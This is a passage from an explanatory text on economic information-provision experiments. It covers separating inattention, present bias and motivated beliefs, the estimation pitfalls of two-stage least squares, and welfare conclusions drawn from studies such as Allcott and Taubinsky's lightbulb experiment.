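If 40 percent of people avoid the information when their own money is at stake, and 30 percent avoid it when only other people's money is at stake, concern for their image explains a quarter of the avoidance. In Exley and Kessler's studies, with a total of 4,626 participants, image concern explained at most 19 to 34 percent. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion, or reluctance to choose between two people's interests. Without the control condition, in which only other people's money is at stake,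 a researcher could attribute far too much avoidance to motivated belief.

Two influences also usually occur together in financial decisions. People may copy a friend's investment because the friend's choice suggests that it is a good one, which economists call social learning. They may also want to own what their friend owns, which is social utility. Haaland and colleagues cite Bursztyn and co-authors (2014), who used information treatments to study how much each matters. News that a friend has bought the investment could have both effects. To isolate social learning, a researcher needs to tell some people that a friend chose the investment but was unable to get it. If they buy more often than people who hear nothing, they have learned from the friend's choice. If people who hear that their friend owns it buy even more often, the further increase reflects social utility.

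### Asking again weeks later

If the effect of a message has faded weeks later, comparing it with the effect of welcome news can suggest whether people forgot the saving or preferred not to remember it. An optional reminder could also reveal the difference, because people who merely forgot have no reason to refuse to see the figure again, whereas motivated believers may prefer not to. A compulsory reminder would not, since motivated believers who accepted the figure once might accept it again.

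Present-biased people may give the same answers in both surveys, because they knew about the saving all along. The follow-up is more useful for checking whether those who said they would buy the appliance have done so.

Serra-Garcia and Szech invited their online participants back after 7 to 10 days for an apparently unrelated task, answering questions about dairy farming. They could first watch a one-minute video about how cows and calves live. Participants were 5 percentage points more likely to watch the video for each extra dollar they had been willing to pay to look inside the envelope. Avoidance was therefore partly a lasting trait, but it wasn't necessarily motivated, since people who dislike effort might avoid both the envelope and the video.

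About 86 percent of participants returned. In any follow-up, the people who most disliked a message may be the least willing to come back, and their absence would make its effect seem to last longer than it did. Comparing return rates between the informed and uninformed groups can reveal this problem. The uninformed group may also learn the fact from someone else in the meantime, which would shrink the difference between the groups even if nobody had forgotten anything.

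### When buyers differ from one another

The prediction table assumes everyone in a group has the same problem, but real customers have a mixture of problems. Suppose a compulsory message raises purchases from 30 to 47 percent. This could happen because 29 percent of buyers are inattentive and the other 71 percent are present-biased, since 0.29 × 88 + 0.71 × 30 ≈ 47. (It is a coincidence that this 29 percent matches the weight on the saving.) It could equally happen because every buyer notices 61 percent of the saving and has a β of 0.47.

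Adding the deferral treatment hardly helps.

| Treatment | 29% inattentive, 71% present-biased | Everyone notices 61%, with β = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Message | 47% | 47% |
| $20 deferred | 54% | 55% |
| Message and deferral | 71% | 72% |

A researcher would need tens of thousands of buyers in each group to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point, and small errors in the assumed purchase formula could easily hide it. The treatments show that inattention and present bias both affect purchases, but not whether some buyers have one and some the other, or everybody has some of each. An official would need to know this to decide whether to target the message at particular customers.

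More treatments would also make the experiment much larger. Four treatments that a researcher can switch on or off independently give 16 combinations to test. Measuring how one treatment changes the effect of another takes about four times as many people as measuring either treatment's effect with the same precision.

Observing the same people before and after a message is more useful here. In the mixed population, 29 percent of buyers would raise their valuation of the appliance by about $28.50 and the rest would not change theirs, while everyone in the uniform population would raise theirs by about $7.30. La Nauze and Myers collected valuations before and after providing information, and the benefit was far from uniform, since about a third of the people they informed made the same choice at every price on the list as they had before.

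Some of that third may have responded in ways the price list could not record. In the second round of choices, 31 percent of participants preferred the LEDs even at the highest price listed, so any further rise in their valuation would not have affected their choices. Answers also vary a little when people repeat a task, and researchers need an uninformed group to measure how much. Some people also stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which makes information look less effective than it is. Haaland and colleagues suggest asking the second question in a different format.

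## When an information treatment does more, or less, than inform

The predictions so far assume that the message about the $40 is a pure nudge. Real buyers may skip, misread or disbelieve a message, or respond to something other than its content, and each failure can make one kind of buyer look like another. The table shows five such failures in the appliance example. As before, 30 percent buy without a message, and a perfect message would raise this to 88 percent among inattentive buyers but leave it unchanged among present-biased buyers and those who dislike the appliance.

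| Buyers' real problem | What goes wrong | Share buying after the message | Likely false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Four in ten skip the text | 65% | Many buyers are impatient or dislike the appliance |
| Inattention | Buyers distrust the source and close a quarter of the gap | 47% | Buyers are protecting a comfortable belief |
| Present bias | Buyers think the $20 has already come off the $40 | 43% | Some buyers had not known the saving |
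| Real dislike | Buyers want to please the researcher, which is worth $10 to them | 54% | Many buyers had overlooked the saving |
| Present bias | The message makes buyers feel guilty about waste, which adds $10 to the appeal of buying | 54% | Many buyers had overlooked the saving |

### Skipped, misread or disbelieved

Researchers can detect skimming by asking people about the saving after they see the message. Haaland and colleagues note that when a treatment states a plain fact, these answers mainly measure whether people paid attention to it and trusted it.

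Dropping the people who evidently skipped the text would bias the comparison, because those who read it are probably more careful shoppers, while the uninformed group still contains both careful and careless ones. A researcher can instead keep everyone and divide the effect by the share who read the message. In the table's first row, (65 − 30)/0.6 gives about 58 percentage points, which is the full rise from 30 to 88 percent. This estimate describes only the readers, and it assumes that the message did nothing to people who skipped it.

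A buyer who can repeat "$40" may still have misunderstood it. It is better to ask how much the buyer gains overall after paying the extra $20. Anyone who thinks the $20 has already been subtracted will answer $40 instead of $20. Percentages cause more confusion than dollar amounts because many people find probabilities hard to interpret. Instructions meant to encourage honesty can also confuse participants. Danz and colleagues found that explaining a complicated payment rule made people's answers less truthful, so Haaland and colleagues advise telling participants that honest answers are in their interest and explaining the mathematics only to those who ask.

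People who have just read "$40" may also write down a number near 40 without having changed their minds. To test for this numerical anchoring, *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) suggests showing some participants an irrelevant number. If people who read that the appliance weighs 40 pounds also raise their estimates of the saving, part of the apparent learning is anchoring. It also helps to ask for beliefs in words as well as numbers, and to ask again later.

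Disbelief is harder to interpret, because a buyer may distrust a manufacturer for good reasons or because she would rather not know. Researchers often ask at the end whether the information seemed credible, but some participants will say yes out of politeness. Politeness has less effect on how much people would pay for the information. A researcher could also tell one random group that the $40 figure comes from the manufacturer and another that it comes from a consumer organisation, provided that both really published it. If only the second group believes it, the source matters, though a buyer who would rather not know might also find the consumer organisation harder to dismiss. Choosing a more striking figure is a poor remedy for a weak response. It gives beliefs more room to move, but Haaland and colleagues warn that people trust information less when it is too extreme.

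Some people also say they disbelieve things they privately accept. American partisans give less partisan answers about the economy when they are paid for accurate ones. But payment can lead people to search for the answer online. Grewenig and colleagues found that paying for accuracy had similar effects to suggesting that people look the answer up. If the uninformed group looks up the saving, its beliefs will end up similar to the informed group's, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that information makes no difference.

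### Hints, feelings and other beliefs

Participants who guess that the researcher favours efficient appliances may choose one to be helpful. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect. Researchers can measure it by telling one random group that they expect them to buy more efficient appliances and another that they expect them to buy fewer. If these explicit statements change purchases by only a few percentage points, an unspoken hint is unlikely to explain a large treatment effect.

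Haaland and Roth developed a different check, the obfuscated follow-up. They invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated study and measured their views again. Nobody receives a treatment in the second study, so if participants don't connect it with the first, the informed group has no more reason than the uninformed group to please the researchers. Using a different layout and consent form helps hide the connection. Demand effects are also less of a concern when choices have real consequences, since few people would change their investments to please a researcher. Participants who are asked what a study is about usually give vague answers. Haaland and colleagues conclude that demand effects may be small in many online experiments but can matter on sensitive subjects.

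An information treatment can change people's choices through their feelings without changing their beliefs. Vilfort and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, distinguish this from feelings that change beliefs. If a homeowner refuses to believe a message about savings because she resents it, a researcher who measures her belief can still estimate how beliefs affect purchases. But if the message makes her buy out of guilt, whatever she believes about the savings, the estimate will be wrong. More persuasive wording makes this error more likely, whether an advertiser or an AI system wrote it.

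Researchers can reduce these side effects with an active control group, which receives different information on the same subject, instead of a passive one, which receives none. For example, if there are two honest estimates of the saving, $30 and $50, researchers can show one to each group in the same words. Any guilt or pressure common to both messages then cancels out when the groups are compared, although the larger figure may still cause more guilt.

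People may also draw conclusions about things the message didn't mention. A buyer who learns that an appliance saves $40 might infer that it is well made, or underpowered. Chopra and colleagues found that people who received information about house prices also changed their expectations of inflation. Researchers can detect this problem by asking about these other beliefs, and giving both groups the same facts about quality would limit it.

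### Bad news that raises demand

Even a credible, neutral message changes what people are thinking about. In Conlon (2025), *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, a buyer's perceived value of a product is the sum, over all its attributes, of

value per unit × [θ × believed level + (1 − θ) × default level].

Here θ is the attention she pays to the attribute, from 0 to 1, and the default is the level she uses when she ignores it. A message can change both the belief and θ.

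Suppose a buyer thinks the appliance saves $70 but counts only a fifth of that saving, with a default of zero. She acts as if it saved $14, and her chance of buying it is 35 percent. A message corrects her belief to $40 and makes her count all of it, so her chance of buying rises to 88 percent. A researcher who ignored attention would see her believed saving fall by $30 and her chance of buying rise, and might infer that people dislike saving money.

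Conlon tested this in an experiment where he knew what every attribute was worth. Online, 590 people each made 80 choices between two options, and one of those choices determined a bonus payment. Option A paid a guaranteed sum, averaging about 40 cents, plus a prize of $1 or $2 if five dice rolled at the end totalled 12 or less. Option B offered some pennies, nickels and dimes and three coloured boxes. Participants had ranked the colours by how much they liked them, and each box added 20, 10 or 0 cents according to its colour's rank. The coins and boxes varied in value by the same amounts.

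A person who always chose the larger payoff would have responded to 10 cents from any source by the same amount, about 13 percentage points. In the first 20 choices, participants responded by 12.8 points to the certain sum, 9.6 to coins, 4.5 to boxes and 1.4 to the expected value of the lottery. Ignorance does not explain these differences, because the 74 percent of participants who correctly stated the value of every coin and colour at the end showed much the same pattern in their choices.

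From the 21st choice, most participants saw a reminder about one attribute of option B, such as "Remember, 12 pennies add $0.12!" Conlon had told them that he picked the attribute at random, and they had to answer a question showing they understood this. The reminder still raised their response to that attribute from 7.4 to 12.5 points per 10 cents. Their responses to everything else fell by a total of 3.8 points, so about three-quarters of the extra attention came at the expense of other attributes.

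The reminders also made people 2.2 points more likely to choose option B, although the news in them was neither good nor bad on average. If people had assumed that an ignored attribute had its usual value, as in many models of rational inattention, drawing attention to it should have made no difference on average. The increase suggests that they instead left the attribute out of their decision.

For the last 20 choices, Conlon turned to the lottery. Participants thought on average that they had a 27 percent chance of winning, but the true chance was about 10 percent. A message with the true odds was therefore bad news for most of them, yet it raised the share choosing option A by 5.1 points. An almost identical message without the odds raised it by 9.1 points. The bad news therefore lowered the share by 4 points, but the extra attention more than offset this. Among people whose estimates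 were right, both messages raised demand by about 8 points.

Participants knew that the topic of the reminders was random, and only 1.2 percent mentioned the reminders when describing how they chose, which suggests that few read them as requests. Conlon also cites De Quidt and colleagues, who openly asked people to change their behaviour as a favour and moved it by only about 0.13 standard deviations across 13 tasks. The reminders may have worked partly by sparing people some arithmetic, but that would bias a researcher's conclusions in the same way. The effect sizes are less certain to carry over to shops, where people rarely make 80 quick choices in a row for small sums.

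An information treatment can mislead a researcher who wants to detect inattention if it distracts buyers from other things they care about, though not if it only draws extra attention to a saving they had neglected. Take the buyers who count the whole $40 saving but dislike the appliance by $28.50. If a reminder of the saving makes them count only 90 percent of the $20 price and of their dislike, the purchase is worth 40 − 18 − 25.65 = −$3.65 to them, and the share buying rises from 30 to 41 percent. This rise makes them look partly inattentive to the saving, although they were already counting all of it.

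The shift persisted at nearly full strength after the reminder was removed, but vanished once a reminder about a different attribute appeared. A message that works alone on a survey page may therefore have less effect in a shop full of other labels.

### Equal attention to both messages

An active control group prevents bad news from appearing to raise demand, because both groups read about the same attribute and only the number differs. But it does not show how much people value that attribute compared with another one, because a message about savings leaves buyers in both groups paying more attention to savings than to noise.

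Conlon could measure the resulting error because a dollar in boxes was worth exactly a dollar in coins. He compared the implied value of boxes under four methods.

| Method | Implied value of a dollar in boxes, relative to a dollar in coins |
|---|---|
| No messages | 53% |
| Messages about a box | 147% |
| Messages about a coin | 31% |
| Parallel messages, some about a box and some about a coin | 110% |

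The last method, parallel active control-group experiments, is his proposed remedy. One experiment varies the information about boxes and another varies the information about coins. The researcher then compares how strongly people respond to each attribute when a message draws attention to it. This method's estimate of 110 percent was not significantly different from the correct 100 percent. Among people who knew all the values, the gap was marginally significant but still smaller than under the other methods.

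The remedy assumes that the two messages draw equal attention to their subjects. Researchers could not usually check this in a shop, where they don't know the true values in advance. They also need honest variation in the information about both attributes. For the appliance, that might mean two credible estimates of its noise and two of its saving.

### Whose response the estimate counts

Even if a message works only by changing beliefs, the usual estimate can misrepresent the average person, because it gives most weight to the people whose beliefs move furthest. Researchers commonly use two-stage least squares, which in its simplest form divides the difference in choices between two randomly assigned groups by the difference in their beliefs. In the appliance example, this ratio estimates βδ.

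In a hypothetical sample, half the buyers are patient, with a β of 0.9, and half are impatient, with a β of 0.3. Both groups have a δ of 1. The patient buyers had more reason to research the saving beforehand, so they close only 0.2 of the gap between their belief and a new figure, while the impatient buyers close 0.8. A random half of the sample reads that the saving is $30, and the rest read that it is $50.

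| | Patient buyer | Impatient buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Difference in belief between the two messages | $4 | $16 | $10 |
| Difference in what the buyer would pay | $3.60 | $4.80 | $4.20 |

The researcher divides $4.20 by $10 and gets 0.42, although the average β is 0.6. The impatient buyer has four times as much weight in this estimate as the patient buyer because her belief moves four times as far. Buyers therefore look more present-biased than they are.

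Balla-Elliott (2025), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, argues that the usual estimate often understates the average effect, because people gather information about things that matter to their decisions. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model implies the same for public facts that people already follow, but it implies that the usual estimate would overstate the average effect for facts that nobody could have looked up.

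With a passive control group the weights can be more unequal, because the patient buyer's initial belief is probably also closer to the truth. Suppose she starts at $35 and the impatient buyer at $20, and the message gives a figure of $40. Her belief rises by $1 and the impatient buyer's by $16, and the ratio falls to 0.34. Some researchers also weight people by the initial gap between their belief and the message, which reduces the estimate to 0.31.

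A passive design can even produce an estimate with the wrong sign. Suppose the message lowers the patient buyer's belief by $10, so that she would pay $9 less, and raises the impatient buyer's belief by $20, so that she would pay $6 more. A comparison of averages divides the total fall of $3 in what they would pay by the total rise of $10 in their beliefs. The result is −0.3, although both buyers value savings, because the patient buyer gets a negative weight. Vilfort and Zhang show that researchers can avoid this by using each person's earlier belief to predict which way the message should move it. Here that gives (9 + 6)/(10 + 20) = 0.5. They advise against some common formulas that combine a general effect of treatment with one that varies with the earlier belief, because the combination can predict the wrong direction for some people.

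Their solution requires that a higher number in the message never lowers anyone's belief. The first condition would fail if the message were about unemployment and the researcher asked about inflation, because people disagree about how the two are related. The solution also requires that people who read a figure they already believe give the same estimate as they would if they had read nothing. In active designs, people must find the high and low figures equally credible.

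Vilfort and Zhang's solution removes negative weights but still gives more weight to people who update more. Balla-Elliott proposes local least squares, which estimates the effect separately among people who respond to information at the same rate, then averages the results across people. In the two-buyer example, the separate estimates are 3.60/4 = 0.9 and 4.80/16 = 0.3, and their average is the correct 0.6.

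The assumptions depend on the design:

- If researchers observe the same people before and after a message, they need to assume that people's choices would have changed equally if their beliefs had changed equally. They also need some people whose beliefs hardly changed.
- With an active control group, they need to assume that people move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever figure they see. The method leaves out people who do not update at all.
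- With a passive control group, they never see how the uninformed would have updated. They have to predict it, either from how uncertain people were beforehand, assuming that everyone finds the message equally precise, or from other characteristics.

Balla-Elliott re-analysed six published experiments and found larger effects in five. In Wiswall and Zafar's study of how expected earnings affect students' choice of major, the estimate rose from 0.32 to 0.87. In a study of recession fears, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.88, a small change given standard errors of about 0.4. In the sixth, a study of protests in Hong Kong, the estimate fell from 0.68 to 0.18, but both figures were imprecise.

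Removing negative weights and weighting people equally can change an estimate in opposite directions. Kumar and colleagues gave firms a forecast of economic growth and studied outcomes including employment. Vilfort and Zhang found that formulas without negative weights gave employment effects 50 to 60 percent as large as those from the formulas they advise against. Balla-Elliott's method, which weights people equally, gave an effect of 1.79, nearly four times the standard estimate of 0.47. Weighting people equally can change the estimate more than removing negative weights does, but it relies on stronger assumptions about how people learn.

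One of those assumptions is that the message affects choices only through beliefs, but Conlon's results cast doubt on it. When the assumption fails, the error is largest for people who barely update their beliefs. If the patient buyer raises her belief by $1, and the reminder itself makes her willing to pay another $3, her ratio is 3.9 instead of 0.9. Standard methods give her little weight, but local least squares counts her fully. In an active design, the reminder affects both groups equally, so it drops out of the comparison. Kumar and colleagues used a passive control group, so some of the fourfold increase could come from attention.

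## From a treatment effect to a measure of mistakes and welfare

A well-run experiment shows how much a message changes what people will pay. Economists who call that change a mistake are relying on three premises:

1. When a person understands her options, her choice is good evidence of what is better for her by her own standards.
2. The message gives her that understanding, so she learns the relevant fact, believes it and has it in mind when she chooses.
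3. The message changes nothing else, including how good each option is for her.

If all three hold, the most a person would pay after the message is what the product is really worth to her, and the change in that amount is the size of her mistake. A buyer who would pay $11.50 extra for the efficient appliance before reading about the saving, and $40 extra afterward, was undervaluing it by $28.50.

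The second and third premises make up the pure-nudge assumption, which researchers can partly check by testing comprehension and looking for side effects. No experiment can establish the first premise, because it is a view about which of a person's judgements should count. Most work in behavioural welfare economics, which studies what makes people better off when their choices may be mistaken, assumes some version of the first premise.

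### Deciding which choices count

Revealed preference gives contradictory rankings when a person makes different choices from the same options. To keep as much of it as possible, Bernheim and Rangel proposed in *Beyond revealed preference* that, roughly, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. This rule never ranks an available option above the one she chose, but it leaves some options unranked.

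The buyer above would pay an extra $10 for the appliance with or without reading the message, so buying it at that price is better for her. At an extra $50, she would refuse it either way, so not buying it is better. At an extra $20, she would buy it only if she had read the message, so the rule doesn't determine which choice is better for her.

To get an answer, a researcher has to exclude one of the two choices. Bernheim and Rangel's approach permits this if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for example by overlooking or misremembering something. That leaves only the informed choice, so the appliance is better for her at $20. Allcott and Taubinsky describe their lightbulb study in these terms. They provisionally treated choices made without the information as suspect, and discarded them if informed people chose differently.

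### The lightbulb experiment

In their online experiment, 1,533 Americans each had $10 to spend on lightbulbs. They chose between a package of one compact fluorescent bulb and a package of four incandescents, each of which normally sold for about $4. Most participants made 15 choices at different relative prices, read two screens of information, and then made the same 15 choices again. The experimenters picked one choice at random, sent the participant the bulbs she had chosen, and let her keep the rest of the money.

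A random 70 percent of participants read that eight years of light costs $56 with incandescents and $16 with compact fluorescents, counting both bulbs and electricity. They also heard the text read aloud, saw a graph, and had to calculate the $40 difference. Of these participants, 64 percent entered the right answer on the first attempt, and 89 percent had done so by the end. The comparison group read about the number of lightbulbs in American buildings and trends in lightbulb sales.

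About 77 percent of the informed group chose the compact fluorescent bulb at equal prices, compared with about 65 percent of the comparison group. Willingness to pay rose by $2.30 on average, but the changes varied widely. About 36 percent of informed participants raised their valuation by between $1 and $10, while many others did not change theirs. In the comparison group, about 90 percent gave a valuation within $2 of their earlier one, so repeating the questions had little effect by itself.

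Allcott and Taubinsky checked the pure-nudge assumption in two ways. Some informed participants also read that compact fluorescents contain mercury and take time to warm up, which made it less obvious that the researchers wanted to promote the bulbs. Their valuations rose by about as much as those of the other informed participants. Another group skipped the first round of choices. Its demand was nearly identical to that of people who completed both rounds, so a wish to appear consistent doesn't seem to have kept people from changing their choices.

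The evidence on beliefs is less reassuring. After the experiment, only about 30 percent of the informed group estimated the saving in line with what they had read. The effect on willingness to pay was 34 percent larger for these participants, so the main estimate may understate the mistakes of people who did not absorb the information. Allcott and Taubinsky treat the pure-nudge assumption as an approximation and call it perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach.

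### From valuations to a subsidy

A subsidy's effect on welfare depends on the average marginal bias, which is the average mistake among people so close to indifferent that the subsidy would change their choice. Because Allcott and Taubinsky observed each person's valuation before the message, they could estimate the average change in valuation separately for people at each initial valuation.

The first $1 of subsidy on the compact fluorescent leads people to switch if they thought this bulb was worth up to $1 less to them than the incandescents, or about 50 cents less on average. Information raised the valuations of such people by an average of $2.11. If this measures their mistake, they gain an average of $2.11 − $0.50 = $1.61 by switching. They make up 12.6 percent of buyers, so the gain per package sold is 0.126 × $1.61, or about 20 cents. The subsidy payment itself is not a gain, because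 taxpayers lose what buyers receive.

The same sum gives the effect of each further increase. A ban on incandescents works like an unlimited subsidy, since it moves everyone to the compact fluorescent.

| Policy step | How much worse switchers thought the new bulb was | Their average marginal bias | Share of buyers who switch | Welfare change per package | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
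| First $1 of subsidy | $0.50 | $2.11 | 12.6% | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Second $1 | $1.50 | $2.16 | 5.2% | +$0.03 | +$0.24 |
| Third $1 | $2.50 | $3.41 | 2.8% | +$0.03 | +$0.26 |
| Fourth $1 | $3.50 | $1.77 | 3.0% | −$0.05 | +$0.21 |
| From $4 to $10 | $5 to $9 | $1.77 | 1.7% | −$0.08 | +$0.13 |
| Ban | $15 | $1.77 | 4.3% | −$0.57 | −$0.44 |

The best subsidy on this list is $3, somewhat more than the $1 to $2 per bulb that electric utilities typically offered. In general, a subsidy should rise until it equals the average marginal bias, which is the average bias of the people who are only just persuaded to switch. A larger subsidy would attract people who dislike the bulb by more than they had underestimated it.

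The ban does badly because of the last 4.3 percent of buyers, who refused the compact fluorescent even when it was free and the incandescents cost $10. The $15 figure for the strength of their preference for incandescents is an assumption based on answers to a hypothetical question. But their choices imply at least $10, and even at $10 the ban would lose more than 20 cents a package if their average bias stayed at $1.77. Inattention and ignorance alone therefore do not justify the ban in this calculation.

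That result is fairly robust, but the ban would raise welfare if every estimate of bias were at least 1.69 times as large, or if some other problem, such as pollution that buyers ignore, added more than $3.60 per package. With biases at the top of their 90 percent confidence intervals, the ban raises welfare by 5 cents.

### Why market share is a poor measure of mistakes

Earlier researchers, including Chetty, Looney and Kroft in work on sales taxes, used a simpler measure, the price cut that would change the number of buyers as much as the information did. In the online experiment, information raised the compact fluorescent's share by 12 percentage points at equal prices and by 7 points when it was $1 cheaper. Among informed people, a $1 price cut raised the share by about 10 points. Information therefore had roughly the effect of a 94-cent price cut, which is less than half the average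 marginal bias of $2.11.

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Of 100 shoppers, ten think an efficient bulb is worth 50 cents less to them than a standard one. Five of the ten have overlooked a saving of $4, and the other five are fully aware of it. The remaining 90 have views so strong that neither information nor a small discount would change their choice.

Information makes the five mistaken shoppers switch. Once everybody is informed, a $1 price cut makes the other five switch, so the price-equivalent measure is $1. But a $1 subsidy without information would change the choices of all ten, whose average mistake is $2. The price-equivalent measure depends on how many people change their choice, not on how far their valuations move. If the overlooked saving were $8, the average mistake would be $4, but the same five people would switch when informed and the measure would still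 be $1.

Information can even reveal large mistakes without changing the market share. Suppose that five of the other 90 shoppers would pay 50 cents more for the efficient bulb because they overestimate its saving by $4. With information, the efficient bulb now gains five buyers and loses five. A $1 subsidy still changes the choices of only the original ten, and their average mistake is still $2.

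Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that the older measure would have distorted the policy conclusions, implying a best subsidy of $1 instead of $3 and a loss from the ban of 79 cents a package instead of 44.

It also limits what we can learn from their second experiment, in which they could observe purchases but not valuations. Research assistants approached shoppers in four large home-improvement stores in Boston, New York and Washington, and 1,087 completed a short survey on a tablet. A random half then saw what each kind of bulb would cost to run, given their own expected use. In a separate randomization, half received a coupon for an extra 20 percent off compact fluorescents, worth about 63 cents a bulb.

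The coupon raised the compact fluorescent's market share by about 10 points. Information raised it by 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 5.8 points with 90 percent confidence. Shoppers were clearly willing to switch bulbs, since they responded to the discount. The stores already displayed energy information, so the comparison group may have known as much as the informed group. If so, there was no mistake left to correct in those stores. But more than half of American lightbulbs were sold elsewhere, often with less information on display.

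Allcott and Taubinsky think the weak response in the stores suggests smaller mistakes, which would strengthen their case against the ban. But in an example they construct, with demand similar to that in the stores, information raises valuations by $2 without changing the market share. The in-store result is therefore good evidence of how a label would affect sales in those stores, but much weaker evidence of how mistaken the shoppers were.

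### When informed people are still impatient

Allcott and Taubinsky account for biases that information does not remove by adding the average of those biases to the subsidy. They found no sign that present bias mattered in their experiment, since participants who seemed more present-biased did not value compact fluorescents less, other things equal. However, they measured present bias with hypothetical questions, and they made everyone choose on the spot, so no one could put off a purchase.

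Where present bias does matter, the size of the subsidy depends on whether present bias counts as a mistake. Take the buyers from an earlier example who notice 48 percent of the appliance's $40 saving and have a β of 0.6. Information raises their valuation by $12.48 and leaves it $16 below the full saving. Two officials could agree about every fact in the experiment and still choose different subsidies. One who regards only the $12.48 as a mistake would offer that amount, while one who also counts the $16 would offer $28.48, which is more than the appliance's whole extra cost.

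Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized the idea of nudging people towards better choices, would side with the second official. They count a lack of self-control as a source of bad decisions, along with a lack of information, attention or cognitive ability. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, distinguishes mistakes about what the options are from a person's direct judgements about what matters to her. He treats weakness of will as a disagreement about aims, possibly between the same person at different times, rather than a failure to pursue a given aim.

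On this view, β need not be an error, but a naive person's false belief that she will be patient tomorrow is one. The earlier buyer keeps putting off the appliance because she expects to buy it next week. If she realized that she would never get round to it, she would compare buying now, which is worth $4 to her today, with not buying at all. Her mistake costs her $4, judged by her preferences today. An official who rejects β altogether would put her loss at $20.

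The buyer with a β of 0.29 makes no factual error when she declines a one-time offer today, though she would have accepted it a month earlier. If both choices count, Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank buying against declining. The purchase is worth somewhere between −$8.50 and $20 to her, and a better information treatment would not narrow that range.

### When a false belief is worth something

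Motivated beliefs raise problems for the second and third premises. If the buyer with the comforting $11.50 estimate closes 43 percent of the gap when she reads the $40 figure, a researcher will record a mistake of about $12 instead of $28.50. If she accepts the figure fully, the message informs her but also takes away a belief that was worth something to her.

Huntington's disease is a much more serious example. It is an incurable inherited disorder that gradually destroys movement and thought, usually from middle age. A person with one affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and she can find out for certain with a blood test. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data on 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they joined a study. The laboratory charge was about $200 to $300, but only about 7 percent took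 the test over the next ten years.

The rest were far too hopeful. Doctors examined them regularly for signs of the disease but did not tell them the results. Those with unmistakable signs put their risk at 52 percent on average, and 11 percent of them reported no risk at all. Their decisions were hopeful too. People who remained uncertain retired at about the same rate as those who were sure they did not have the gene, while people who knew they had it retired at more than twice that rate.

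Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model of optimism. Suppose a healthy life with the right plans is worth 1 and an ill life with the right plans is worth 0. Suppose also that the wrong plans lower either value by 0.3, and that anticipating an outcome counts half as much as living through it.

Without the test, a person with a 50 percent risk believes she is healthy and plans accordingly. Her anticipation is worth 0.5, and her life is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.35 on average, for a total of 0.85. With the test, her plans are always right and her life is worth 0.5 on average, but her anticipation is worth only 0.25, for a total of 0.75. She is therefore worse off with the test even if it is free. A researcher who looked only at her plans would conclude that the test gains her 0.15 and would miss the 0.25 she loses in anticipation. If anticipation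 had a weight of a tenth instead of a half, the test would make her better off by 0.1.

Oster and colleagues conclude that people who avoid the test are not necessarily making a mistake. Their model also fits the finding that people are more likely to take the test as their symptoms worsen, because acting as if healthy then becomes more harmful. But the claim that hopeful beliefs are worth holding rests on their assumption that people adopt whichever beliefs serve them best. The data show that these people's beliefs were wrong and affected their plans, but not that the comfort outweighed the harm in any particular case. Larger prizes often failed to reduce wishful thinking in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, so people may keep a comforting belief even when it does them more harm than good.

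In the appliance example, the buyer gains $20 if the message leads her to buy, minus whatever her old belief was worth to her. If that belief was worth $25, learning the truth leaves her $5 worse off. But a subsidy could lead her to buy without changing her belief. The $28.50 change in valuation would then be a sensible guide to the subsidy, although it greatly overstates what she gains from learning the truth.

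### Is there a true preference to recover?

So far the argument has assumed that fully informed people would have a definite valuation. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt this. They describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and could then sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Both groups faced the same options and knew the same facts, so more information could not show which figure is correct.

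In another of their examples, a study by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks when they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The time of day when a worker chooses seems a poor reason to prefer a chocolate bar a week later, but the effect of that time on the choice doesn't show whether the worker really prefers the chocolate or an apple.

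Infante and colleagues argue that economists who try to correct such choices are imagining a rational agent inside each person, who has consistent preferences but cannot act on them because of psychological quirks. Nobody has explained how this agent would decide on $3.12, $7.12 or any other amount. If even a person's underlying preferences depend on context, removing her errors will not reveal a consistent set. Infante and colleagues accept one kind of exception, where the options have an objective ranking. When energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, for example, it is reasonable to say that a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price.

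Bernheim replies that his approach with Rangel needs no inner agent, because it corrects only errors of fact or logic. His example is a wowho picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and she would have chosen the red box, which contains apples, if she had looked inside the boxes. When people are equally well informed and still choose differently, as with the mugs, the approach gives a range of values. If someone would value the mug at $3.12 or $7.12 depending on the question, buying it for $2 makes them better off, and buying it for $5 makes them neither better nor worse off.

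Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, accepts the judgement about the fruit but rejects another of Bernheim's applications, his study of compound interest with Ambuehl and Lusardi. Suppose a person values a $100 investment that will pay $200 in ten years more highly than a $100 investment that will grow by 7.2 percent a year for ten years, though both pay almost the same amount. If she shows that she doesn't understand compound interest, the researchers treat her valuation of the first as correct and her valuation of the second as a possible error.

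Sugden objects that a final payout and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. The researchers assume that an investor works out the payout and then discounts it at her own rate of impatience, but people without financial training probably don't think in these two steps. Sugden thinks economists are treating an investor's ignorance of their methods as proof that she makes mistakes in everyday life.

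Bernheim's answer, which researchers could test, is that people who see only the growth rate might pay to learn the final payout, but people who already know the payout might pay nothing to learn the growth rate. If so, they consider the payout more useful. This would support Bernheim's side, but perhaps not strongly, since La Nauze and Myers found that people's willingness to pay for energy information was almost unrelated to how much it helped them.

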